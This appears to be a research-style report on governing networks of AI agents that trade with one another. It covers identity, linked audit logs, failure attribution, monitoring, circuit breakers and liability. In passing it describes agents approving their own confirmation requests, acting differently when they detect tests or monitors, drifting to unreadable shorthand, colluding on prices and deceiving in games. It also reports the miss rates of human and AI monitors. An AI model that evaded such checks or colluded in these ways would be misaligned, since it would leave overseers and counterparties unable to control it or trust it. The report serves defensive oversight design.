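An agent's requests can reveal more about its user than ordinary web browsing does. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If airlines, clinics and recruiters all saw the same agent ID, they could combine what they knew about that person. Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and that leaked activity logs could help attackers choose their targets.

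Agents could reduce this risk by using a different identifier with each company and revealing only the permission that a task requires. An intermediary would keep the link between those identifiers and the user in case of a dispute. This protects people from the companies they deal with, but it makes the intermediary an attractive target for thieves and governments. For low-risk tasks, such as searching for hotel rooms, it is better not to require a user's identity.

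#### Agents without an issuer

A commercial platform can issue IDs to the agents it hosts, but someone who runs an open-source agent at home has no comparable issuer. If websites admit only agents from well-known platforms, identity rules will strengthen those platforms. Web Bot Auth partly solves this problem by letting anyone who controls a web address publish a key there. The key gives a self-hosted agent a recognisable identifier, though nobody vouches for its owner.

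Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, which made secure connections almost universal by issuing free certificates to websites automatically. Nobody has built an equivalent for agents, and Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding could do so. Withdrawing an agent's credentials would be difficult, because no central provider stays in contact with everyone who might check them. Current systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which suits short tasks better than agents that run for months.

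#### One party with many identities

A dishonest supplier can use extra agents to praise it as well as to complain about its rivals, and a buyer that counted recommendations would mistake these agents for satisfied customers. Reid and colleagues warn that language models tend to give praise too much weight when they summarise an agent's reputation, which may make the problem worse. The buyer should count principals instead of agents. On Moltbook, this would have reduced every 88 identities to one, on average.

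Identity binding makes this possible only if one person cannot create many principals as well as many agents. Reid and colleagues propose at most one root credential per person, but the usual ways of checking this rely on official documents or phone numbers and are hard to apply on a large scale. A person can also set up several companies. Web Bot Auth does not try to stop an agent from abandoning one address and starting again at another. The manufacturer can protect itself by placing only small orders with newcomers, but this makes it harder for honest new suppliers to compete.

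#### Agents that look like ordinary users

An agent that works inside its user's browser may send a website the same cookies and device details as the user would. Loosemore therefore advises organisations to treat a login as evidence of control over the account, not as proof that a person is acting. Identity checks cover only agents that declare themselves, so he also recommends safeguards on the action that work whether or not the website can detect an agent: a spending cap, a fresh request for confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the result.

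They also inconvenience human customers, and confirmation can fail if the agent can answer the request. An agent with access to its user's email, for example, could open the message and click "Yes". For a large purchase, the request should go through a channel that the agent cannot operate, such as a separate device.

#### A known agent can still behave badly

Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates an agent or whether the agent is benign. An attacker may have taken over a properly identified agent, and the thieves in the Drift breach used valid tokens. An honest principal can also have an unreliable agent.

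Confirming identity lets the supplier refuse an agent that has caused trouble before, warn its principal or seek compensation. These remedies come after the damage, and compensation depends on the principal's ability to pay, so the supplier still has to decide how much credit to give a customer whose identity it has confirmed.

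## Reconstructing what happened from several organisations' records

Even after a supplier has confirmed who its customer is, the two may have to work out why an order went wrong. In the earlier example, the bearings arrived on 3 November, after the production line had stopped, because the supplier mistook the manufacturer's delivery deadline for a shipping date. If the supplier's sales agent booked the truck, each of the three firms has a log of only its own part of the purchase.

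| Firm | Reference | Requested by | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | PO-7731 | purchasing-agent-3 | 09:02 | Sent order for 2,000 bearings, deadline 31 October |
| Supplier | Task 58c2 | Customer 1140 | 14:03 | Accepted order, shipping 31 October |
| Freight firm | F-209 | Supplier's web account | 13:59 | Booked truck for 31 October, arriving 3 November |

### Why the logs do not join

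The three references have nothing in common. A2A gives each task an identifier that the manufacturer and the supplier can both record, but the supplier's booking with the freight firm is a separate task. An investigator could match the entries by quantity and date, though this would fail if the supplier shipped several similar orders that day.

The recorded times are misleading too. The manufacturer logs local time, five hours behind the supplier's, and the freight firm's clock is five minutes slow. The freight firm therefore seems to have booked the truck before the manufacturer placed the order.

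Each firm also identifies the requester differently. The freight firm recorded only an account that many of the supplier's employees and agents share, so it cannot tell which of them made the booking. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, notes that two companies generally have no earlier agreement covering such an interaction, so they lack a common identity scheme.

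*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a traveller with the same problem. The traveller's agent asks a booking agency's agent for a cheap flight, and that agent contacts an airline's agent. The traveller ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Without linked records, the traveller cannot work out which of the three agents was at fault, and so whom to ask for a refund.

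Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that regulators should require a record of every handoff: which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Such a record would expose the misunderstanding about the bearings, because "deadline 31 October" would appear beside "shipping 31 October". But the manufacturer also needs to know which company deployed each agent, and the developer's name does not identify that company.

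### A trace identifier that travels with the request

The first fix is to give the whole purchase one identifier. The purchasing agent creates a random trace identifier and attaches it to the order, and the sales agent copies it into the freight booking. Each firm logs the identifier beside its own reference and records which event prompted each entry.

| Record | Trace identifier | Prompted by |
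|---|---|---|
| M1: manufacturer sends order | 7f3a | Manager's request |
| S1: supplier accepts order | 7f3a | M1 |
| F1: freight firm books truck | 7f3a | S1 |

The investigator can now put the events in order even if the clocks disagree. Accurate clocks still matter for other questions, such as whether a manager lowered a spending limit before or after the agent used it.

Web services already pass identifiers like this to one another using a standard called W3C Trace Context. Kühlewind and Birkholz want to extend it to cover who is acting, on whose behalf and with what permission. They propose four types of record:

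- **Interaction records** contain what people and agents told one another, such as the manager's request for bearings.
- **Delegation records** contain the authority that one party gave another, with its limits.
- **Authorisation transition records** contain each change in that authority, such as a lower spending limit.
- **Action records** contain what an agent did, as observed by the system where the action took effect.

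The last type of record matters because an agent's own account of its actions may be wrong. For a payment, the payment service would write this record. The chain of records still breaks if any firm drops the identifier, so a marketplace would have to make passing it on a condition of membership.

### What a signature proves

Each firm then signs its records, the way an authorisation server signs a token. The signature shows that the holder of the firm's key vouched for a record and that nobody has changed it since. The freight firm could not later change "arriving 3 November" to "arriving 31 October" and present the altered record as the original.

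A signature does not prove that the event happened as stated. If the freight firm signs a record of delivery on 31 October while the truck is still on the road, the record is false even though the signature is valid. The manufacturer would need independent evidence, such as a scan at the factory gate.

Remote attestation adds evidence about which software produced a record and how that software was configured. This makes it harder to substitute a program that writes false entries, but a properly configured program can still record a wrong date that someone gave it. Kühlewind and Birkholz also advise separating the recorder from the agent, because an agent's own records cannot by themselves convince a third party. They acknowledge that their design does not help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude.

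### A log that reveals tampering

The freight firm could still sign a second version of its record and destroy the first. A shared log prevents this by fixing each record's contents when the firm submits it. A simple version uses a hash function H, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The fingerprint of entry n is

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

where rₙ is the record and hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint. If somebody alters entry 40, its fingerprint changes, and so do those of all later entries. Any company that kept the fingerprint of entry 50 can detect the alteration.

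The log's operator gives the freight firm a receipt, which proves that the record existed in that form when the firm registered it. A dishonest operator could show different versions of the log to different companies, so members should compare fingerprints or register important records in more than one log.

A firm can withhold a record that makes it look bad, and no logging system can prevent this. But if the freight booking is recorded as a response to S1 and S1 is missing, the investigator at least knows whom to ask.

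In another draft submitted to the IETF, the user signs a statement of the agent's authority, which goes into an append-only log before the agent starts, so the company running the agent cannot rewrite that statement after a dispute begins.

### Who may read the records

Complete records would reveal the supplier's costs, its other customers and perhaps the steelworks it buys from, which the manufacturer could then approach directly. The firms can avoid most of this disclosure by putting only fingerprints of their records in the shared log. Each firm keeps its full records and, if there is a dispute, gives them to an agreed investigator, who checks them against the fingerprints.

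Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that registering a fingerprint still reveals that an interaction took place, and that a trace passed between companies can reveal the size of a job and everyone who took part in it. They suggest that at each company's boundary, the list of earlier participants be replaced with a code that only the originating company can decode. An investigator would then need that company's cooperation.

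Private users face a greater risk, because prompts often contain personal information. Using a different identifier with each company protects their privacy, but it prevents tracing across companies unless an intermediary holds the links between identifiers. Personal data should stay out of any append-only log, because a company may later have to delete it.

Full records are also expensive to keep. An agent's input at each step usually repeats earlier messages, so the text grows faster than the number of steps. Kühlewind and Birkholz give no cost estimates. A sensible compromise would be to register fingerprints for every order, keep full inputs only for orders above a certain value, and delete those inputs once the dispute period has ended.

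### The state of the standards

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common names for the data that software records about its own activity. Its AI conventions cover agent steps and tool calls, and version 1.39 added MCP, according to Greptime (2026). The project still labels its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* as "Development". In June 2026 it moved the AI conventions to a separate repository, which had no official release by 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). While these names can still change, two companies may describe the same tool call differently.

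Even with shared names, the companies still have to decide how to connect their records. Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* asked the IETF in May 2026 for a session on this problem. It argued that system logs, tracing tools and authorisation systems each capture part of what happened, but that there is no common way to link them across organisations. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

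A session under the same name took place at IETF 127 in San Francisco, as Flanagan reports. The IETF's agenda ruled out presentations of proposed solutions and set aside 30 minutes to discuss the scope and charter of a possible working group, so standards developers were still discussing what to standardise. The architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz is an individual proposal with no formal standing, so for now companies that want linked records have to agree on a format by contract or through a marketplace.

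### Finding the responsible agent automatically

Even with linked records, someone still has to find the step that went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) proposed using a language model for this. The model can read the whole log at once, check one step at a time, or repeatedly halve the log to narrow down where the mistake is. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs.

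Researchers score these methods on whether they name the right agent and the right step. Naming the agent is easier, because an agent may act many times in a run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Who&When, models that read only the agents' outputs named the right agent about half the time and the right step about 13% of the time.

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a dataset of 220 failed runs from three systems. It includes each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. They gave an investigating agent different amounts of information, along with the correct answer to the original task.

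| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Inputs, outputs and system configuration | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Without the correct answer, the figures in the middle row fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. In one of the systems, Magentic-One, the investigator located only 8% of the mistakes made in the first third of a run, compared with 52% of those in the last third. The misunderstanding about the bearings also began early, with the first message.

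Methods have since improved. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) passes the log through a language model and trains a second program to recognise faulty steps from the model's internal activity. It beat the best earlier method by 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points on the two parts of Who&When. But *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was still markedly worse at identifying the faulty step than at identifying the agent responsible.

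None of these studies tested an investigation where the record was split between companies. Chen and colleagues deliberately studied developers who can see everything. A manufacturer that has only the supplier's messages is closer to the first row of the table, and does not even have the messages between the supplier's own agents. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone. Automated attribution can suggest where to look first, but it is far too inaccurate to decide who pays for the stopped production line.

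### Cause and blame

Jin and colleagues use the definition of a root cause that came with Who&When. It is the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success:

t* = min {t : correcting action t makes the run succeed}

Several corrections would have worked in the bearings case. The manufacturer could have written "at the factory by 31 October", or the sales agent could have asked what the date meant or booked a truck for 28 October. The definition selects the manufacturer's order only because it came first, even though the order was correct by the manufacturer's own conventions.

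Chen and colleagues take account of each agent's role, attributing a failure to a later agent if that agent had the job of catching the mistake and missed it. Under this rule, the supplier would be responsible if the marketplace required sellers to confirm the arrival date. The same events can therefore lead to a different answer depending on who had a duty to check. Liability law also has to settle such duties, and a log can only record what happened.

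Human experts also sometimes disagree about which agent and which step caused a failure. Before they discussed uncertain cases, the people labelling TraceElephant scored 0.72 for agreement on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Who&When Pro, a later dataset, contains runs into which researchers inserted one known error, but *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of its runs still have several acceptable answers. When sellers' agents keep prices high by responding to one another, there may be no faulty step to find.

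#### Testing a cause by rerunning events

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that an investigator cannot tell by reading a log what caused a failure and what happened alongside it. They say the investigator should restore the system to the moment in question, change one thing and let it continue, to see whether it still fails.

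A system restored from a saved state may not behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system that used no language model and whose tools failed at random. Copies restored with the same random seed, the starting point for a sequence of random numbers, always agreed with one another. But they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed this. The saved states omitted the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and adding it made all 24 match the original run.

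The three firms would have to restore all their agents to the same moment, and a company that rents its model may be unable to reproduce the original output exactly. Having each firm test its own part is more practical. The supplier could give its sales agent the original order 50 times, then the same order with "at the factory by 31 October", and compare how often the agent books an earlier truck. This would be good evidence of how the wording affects the sales agent, but not of how the other firms' agents would have responded.

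### Pooling reports of incidents

If the firms cannot link their logs, they can still report the failure to a shared body, which Chan and colleagues propose as part of agent infrastructure. A report might give the date, the protocol version, the kind of agent involved, what went wrong and the cost. It need not include prices or prompts, so firms have less reason to withhold it.

A marketplace can learn little from one report of late bearings. But if 30 buyers report deliveries a few days late, and all of them used the same "deadline" field, the marketplace can investigate that field without tracing any single order. Pooled reports could also help with a breach like the one at Salesloft Drift, where each customer could examine only its own account but all used the same product.

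Companies may not report failures that embarrass them, or may not recognise that a failure involved an agent. US aviation reduces the first problem through a confidential system run by NASA, which removes identifying details from pilots' reports before sharing them. The marketplace could do the same for its members, but it would first have to check that each report came from a real member. Because the pooled reports would not include names, the manufacturer would still need the supplier's and the freight firm's records to recover its loss.

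## Monitoring, testing and halting a network with many owners

Linked logs and incident reports help the three firms only after the bearings have arrived late. To prevent such a loss, someone has to notice the problem while the agents are still working and have the power to stop them. Companies usually try to do this by having a person approve each important action, which is practical for one agent that makes a few purchases a day but not in a busy network.

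### Why human approval does not scale

A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 50 agents form 1,225 pairs and 100 agents form 4,950. A reviewer who needs two minutes per decision can check 30 an hour. If each pair among the 50 agents produced one decision an hour, checking them all would take 41 reviewers working without breaks.

Most agents deal with far fewer counterparties. If each of the 50 agents dealt with four others, there would be 100 active pairs, and four reviewers could handle one decision an hour from each pair. But agents can make many more decisions than that, and the reviewers would still see them one at a time. For example, when companies' agents reserve more trucks than they need, each reservation looks reasonable to the person approving it, and only someone who adds up the reservations can foresee the shortage.

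People are still the main safeguard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, of which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results and 68% ran for at most ten steps before somebody intervened. It also describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A company therefore can't use an agent's accuracy score to work out how many reviewers it needs.

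### How well people and AI monitors review agents

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. A controlled study provides stronger evidence. Researchers inserted a dangerous command that looked like a routine request partway through the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's AI monitor, which approves or blocks actions in the user's place, caught it 89% of the time, regardless of session length. Anthropic benefits commercially when its agents are interrupted less, but other researchers have also found signs of declining attention.

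*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' contributions to open-source software. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviewing period to 36.8% in the second. Reviewers also made 22% fewer line-specific comments in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everyone. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, but the two increase together, so the data can't cleanly separate their effects.

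Reviewers can also be confident and wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and missed defects that gave no outward sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. A better display may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer. The researchers later designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

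AI monitors don't get tired, but their accuracy depends heavily on the cases they judge. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports earlier figures from Anthropic, in which the monitor missed 17% of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary traffic. An outside test on 128 ambiguous server-management scenarios found a miss rate of 81%, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. An AI monitor is therefore best suited to clear dangers, such as a payment to an unknown account. An unusually large discount could be a bargain or a fraud, and deciding which requires a person with time to investigate.

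#### Choosing what people should review

Sending more decisions to a person can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who catches every dangerous action at first but becomes less reliable after C reviews. On review number ℓ, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% on the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied the model to 125 coding-agent actions that software had scored for risk. When the reviewer checked all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64%, 42% got through, even though some dangerous actions were never reviewed. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to data from real reviewers. It is a good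 reason to measure reviewers' fatigue, but the 64% applies only to this model and set of actions.

A company can measure its reviewers' attention by planting errors among the requests and counting how many they catch, provided other software stops the ones they miss. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and rotating people between tasks. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system would slow down, pause low-priority agents or call in more people. They would also leave some decisions entirely to people, so that reviewers keep the skills they need to judge the rest.

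### Coordination transparency

Better approval procedures still examine one action at a time. Jeremiah Bohr (2026) argues that they can create an illusion of control, because people see an interface with controls while the important outcomes come from coordination between agents. Bohr proposes observing and steering that coordination directly, an approach called coordination transparency. It has four parts, which a bearings marketplace could put into practice as follows.

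| Part | Possible use in the marketplace | What the operator would need |
|---|---|---|
| **Interaction logging** | Record every request, offer and acceptance between members' agents | A shared identifier for each purchase |
| **Live coordination monitoring** | Compare sellers' price changes every few minutes | Access to the records as they arrive |
| **Intervention hooks** | Delay orders or suspend one seller's agent | Software that obeys the command, and a contractual right to give it |
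| **Boundary conditions** | Stop any company from reserving more than a quarter of the stock | Members' agreement on the limit |

The parts depend on one another. An operator with logs and live monitoring but no hooks could see a buying spree but be unable to stop it. Bohr's argument is theoretical, so the evidence has to come from studies of the separate parts. The argument also fits a federated setting much better than an open one, where nobody can install hooks in a stranger's agent.

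Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish between making information available and making it understood, and add that more transparency between agents can make the overall outcome worse. A public feed of every seller's prices would help the marketplace operator detect collusion, but it would also help sellers' agents notice and respond to a rival's price cut, which makes collusion easier to sustain. The operator should therefore keep the detailed feed to itself.

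People also want different things from transparency. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people who had built multi-agent systems at one large technology company. One wanted step-by-step records of agents' messages, while others wanted a plain statement of what a system could not do. A marketplace's investigators would need the message records, and its customers would need the statement of limits.

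### Patterns across many companies' agents

Population-level monitoring means observing patterns across many organisations' agents instead of one agent's behaviour. Three patterns are directly relevant to the failures that checks on single agents miss.

| Pattern | Data needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Sellers change prices together** | Every seller's prices with exact times, plus costs that affect them all | Researchers have studied past prices this way; live monitoring of agents is a proposal |
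| **Buyers switch suppliers together** | Which company switched, when, and between which suppliers | Proposal |
| **A few agents influence many others** | Messages between agents, and how each recipient then acted | Proposal; researchers have tested related measures in laboratory games |

Prices can move together for innocent reasons. If steel becomes more expensive, every bearings supplier may raise its price in the same week. The operator has to remove the effect of shared costs before checking whether one seller's price changes predict another's. Responses to price cuts are especially informative, since German petrol stations became quicker to match a rival's cut where every local station had adopted pricing software.

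Correlated switching is easier to express in numbers. Suppose each of n agents changes supplier on a given day with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' decisions is c. The number that switch has a variance of

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)c]

With 100 agents and a daily switching probability of p = 0.1, an average of ten switch each day. If they decide independently, the variance is 9 and the standard deviation is 3. If the correlation between any two agents' decisions is c = 0.1, the variance is about 98 and the standard deviation is almost 10, so a day with 30 switches is only two standard deviations above average. The operator can compare the variance it observes with 9 and may detect the danger before a mass switch happens. It would still have to find out whether the agents share a model or were all responding sensibly to the same discount.

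Tomašev and colleagues propose mapping which agents influence which others and looking for concentrations of influence. A simple measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of the agents' shares of influence. If 50 agents each have 2%, the sum is 50 × 0.02² = 0.02. If one agent has half the influence and the other 49 share the rest equally, it is about 0.26. The shares are hard to estimate because a log shows who sent a message but not whether it changed the recipient's decision. Reid and colleagues also point out that on the open internet no single platform relays all the agents' messages, so nobody has a complete log.

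#### Why false alarms multiply

Each pattern that the operator watches adds another chance of a false alarm. If one test raises a false alarm with probability α, then k independent tests raise at least one with probability

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

With α = 1%, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 10% for ten tests and 63% for 100. If the operator tested every pair among 50 sellers, it would get about 12 false alarms in each round of testing. If five pairs were colluding and the test caught four of them, the operator would have about 16 alarms, three quarters of them false.

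The operator could demand stronger evidence, but to keep the chance of any false alarm near 1%, it would have to set α at about 0.0008% for each pair, and it would then miss many real cases. Repeating the test on the following week's prices is more promising. If chance variations in the two weeks are independent, the second test removes nearly all the false alarms and keeps about three of the four real cases, though customers pay the high price for another week. A sudden rise in the price of steel could still set off hundreds of alarms at once if the operator has not allowed for it. It is therefore better to investigate a seller after an alarm than to suspend it automatically.

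### Testing agents together

Monitoring can begin only once agents are trading. Before then, marketplace members can test their agents jointly by connecting the ones they intend to use to a copy of the marketplace with imaginary money and stock. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents and a limited set of actions, then making the test more realistic. The testers introduce faults, such as a delayed reply, a corrupted stock figure or two tools that contradict each other, and observe whether the group stops the fault or spreads it. A joint test could have revealed that the manufacturer and the supplier meant different things by "deadline", if someone had compared the delivery date with the date the manufacturer expected.

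One successful run proves little, because agents may act differently the next time. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, testers need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Ten companies with one agent each form 45 pairs, so testing every pair this thoroughly takes about 13,500 runs. Testing larger groups takes more runs, and a company that changes its model may have to start again.

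A company that can't arrange a joint test can build imitation counterparties. Reid and colleagues consider this less valid because the results depend on the company's assumptions about other people's agents. If the manufacturer uses a copy of its own agent as the supplier, both copies will probably take "deadline" to mean the day the goods reach the factory, and the test will miss the misunderstanding. A better test would vary the models, instructions and definitions, and include a dishonest seller. Even a good simulation goes out of date, because an agent that passed against a handful of competitors may face dozens six months later. Some agents may also behave differently when they detect a test or a monitor, so a clean result cannot prove that a network is safe.

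Researchers have built several arenas in which agents interact, and have seen group failures in them. Agents overfished in GovSim, tended to take the first offer in Magentic Marketplace, and searched for an invented contact list in the AI Village. In another arena, WOLF, agents play Werewolf, a game of finding hidden enemies in a group. The deceivers won 70% of games, whereas the two sides are roughly evenly matched when competent humans play.

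Results from WOLF suggest that agents would struggle to recognise a dishonest counterparty. In another experiment that Reid and colleagues cite, adding one persuasive hostile agent to a debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. A company that tested its agent only with honest partners would miss this weakness.

None of the four arenas is the kind of joint test a marketplace needs, because a single team set up and ran all the agents. Reid and colleagues call for a permanent arena where independent organisations can enter their own agents and share the results. They cite Scaling Trust, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, as one effort to develop suitable environments.

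### Circuit breakers, from trigger to restart

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically slows or halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, so it can act before anyone has read the alarm. Suppose the marketplace normally receives 200 orders for bearings an hour and sets three thresholds.

| Orders per hour | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| 400 | Each company may place only one order every ten minutes |
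| 800 | New orders stop for 15 minutes, while deliveries and payments for existing orders continue |
| 1,600, or a second pause on the same day | New orders stop until an employee restarts trading |

During the pause, the operator tells members what has happened, looks for the cause and decides whether to exclude particular agents. Members have to pass the command on to any sub-agents. Reid and colleagues also suggest giving sub-agents a limited lifespan, so that any that miss the command eventually stop by themselves.

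A careless restart can repeat the problem. If orders were arriving at 800 an hour, about 200 would be waiting after a 15-minute halt. If the agents sent them all within one minute, the rate would reach 12,000 an hour and trip the circuit breaker again. The operator should let companies withdraw orders they no longer need, then release the rest in small batches, in random order.

#### Lessons from financial markets

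The five-second pause during the flash crash of 2010 suggests that a short halt can work, but badly chosen thresholds can make a panic worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in a leading index and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. Falling prices reached both limits on two of the first four trading days. The regulator then suspended the rule and acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which investors hurried to sell as prices approached the limit. The United States sets its limits higher and further apart. Trading there pauses for 15 minutes after falls of 7% and 13% and stops for the day after a fall of 20%.

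Purchasing agents could likewise rush to order just before an expected halt. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the triggers for shared resources secret so agents can't exploit them. Secrecy makes it harder for honest companies to plan, so the marketplace could publish what happens at each stage and keep only the exact thresholds secret.

An exchange can halt trading effectively when it runs the main market. But bearings buyers' agents could move to another marketplace or to suppliers' own websites within seconds, so a halt might only move the rush elsewhere. Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has brought the operators together to plan halts across platforms. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business.

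#### The harm a halt can do

A halt harms companies that have done nothing wrong, and it harms them more the more they depend on the network. A hospital may be unable to order a part for a broken ventilator because pump makers' agents are panicking over bearings. Suppose a full halt costs members $20,000 and, if the alarm is real, prevents a loss of $100,000. If one alarm in four is real, the average benefit of halting is

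0.25 × $100,000 − $20,000 = $5,000

If slowing the orders costs only $2,000 and prevents half the loss, the average benefit is

0.25 × $50,000 − $2,000 = $10,500

With these figures, the operator should slow trading first and stop it only if the evidence becomes stronger.

The operator could exempt urgent orders, but every agent would then have a reason to call its order urgent. To discourage false claims, it could charge a fee for the exemption and refund buyers who later prove their need. Members can also protect themselves by holding spare stock and employing someone who knows how to order by telephone.

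### Objections to monitoring the whole network

#### Companies will not share their data

Suppliers have good reason to hide their costs and customers, especially from a marketplace that also competes with them. Much of the monitoring can be done without this information. The operator already has the prices and orders on its own site, and members could report hourly totals for the rest of their trade. Reid and colleagues report that in a 2025 trial by the payment network Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

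But fraud harms all the banks, while sellers can profit from collusion. A marketplace therefore can't rely on goodwill and would have to make reporting a condition of membership. Hourly totals could show a surge in orders but wouldn't identify the agents behind it.

#### The monitor becomes powerful

An operator that also sells bearings could use its rivals' data to undercut them. A thief who broke into the monitoring system would get every member's records, and an attacker who controlled the circuit breaker could stop the whole market. Members can reduce these risks by having one body monitor the network and giving another the power to order long halts, with an outside auditor overseeing both. Short automatic pauses would not need the second body's approval.

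Deleting detailed records after a few days would leave less for a thief to steal, but it would make slow changes harder to detect. Each company could also analyse its own data and share only the results. Reid and colleagues consider such methods a candidate for use on the open internet but say they are at an early stage.

#### People may be unable to read the messages

Current agents mostly write to one another in ordinary language, because developers trained their models on human text. Reid and colleagues warn that agents could drift towards shorthand that outsiders cannot understand. Two agents that have traded for a year might reduce an order to "as 14, minus 2", meaning the terms of order 14 with delivery two days earlier. There are already signs of a similar problem within a single model. Anthropic's report on testing Claude Fable 5, known as a system card, discusses the model's tendency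 to produce illegible reasoning after training for performance.

The marketplace can require every binding message to include readable fields for the goods, price, date and authority. Its software can reject a message if a field is empty, and its staff can compare the fields with what the companies later ship and pay. These checks are useful even if the fields do not reveal why an agent agreed to the deal. Requiring readable fields may slow trading slightly, since agents can't use their most compact format.

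Reid and colleagues also recommend testing whether people can still follow the agents' work. Reviewers try to reconstruct what happened and why in a sample of completed jobs, and the company measures how often they are right and how long they take. If the marketplace repeated this test every three months, it could spot a fall in accuracy and tighten the message format before a dispute depended on those records.

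## Legal responsibility and public rules

The manufacturer's production line stopped because the bearings did not arrive until 3 November. Suppose this cost the manufacturer $90,000. The companies' records may show how the two agents came to read "deadline" differently, but not who should pay. The law normally leaves a loss with whoever suffers it unless somebody else broke a promise or a legal duty. The manufacturer, which deployed the purchasing agent, will bear the $90,000 unless it wins a claim against another company.

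| Possible defendant | What the manufacturer would try to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier** (the counterparty) | It promised to deliver to the factory by 31 October | The order says only "deadline" |
| **Seller of the purchasing agent** | The agent did not work as the sales contract promised | The agent used the word as the manufacturer does, and such contracts often cap damages |
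| **Developer of the language model** | Careless development caused the misunderstanding | It may have no contract with the manufacturer, and the model did not malfunction |
| **Tool provider** | Its stock server gave false information | The stock count was correct |
| **Protocol operator** | It should have defined "deadline" | A2A's maintainers never promised to define commercial terms |

### Contracts made by agents

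The manufacturer's best chance is a contract claim, because a seller that misses a promised delivery date usually owes damages even if it took every care. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The United Nations' trade law commission included a similar rule in its 2024 model law on automated contracting, which countries can copy. The supplier therefore can't get out of the contract merely because none of its employees read the order.

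The companies may still disagree about what they promised. In the 1864 English case *Raffles v Wichelhaus*, a buyer and a seller agreed on a sale of cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, each side said it meant a different one, and the seller could not make the buyer take the cotton. A court today would first ask how a reasonable supplier would have understood "deadline". Traders already have standard delivery terms, called Incoterms, that fix where the seller's responsibility ends. A marketplace could require agents to use them.

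Even if the supplier broke its promise, it might not owe the full $90,000. In *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to award the owners their lost profits because the carrier had no reason to foresee the stoppage. The purchasing agent could strengthen a later claim by stating in the order that late delivery would stop production.

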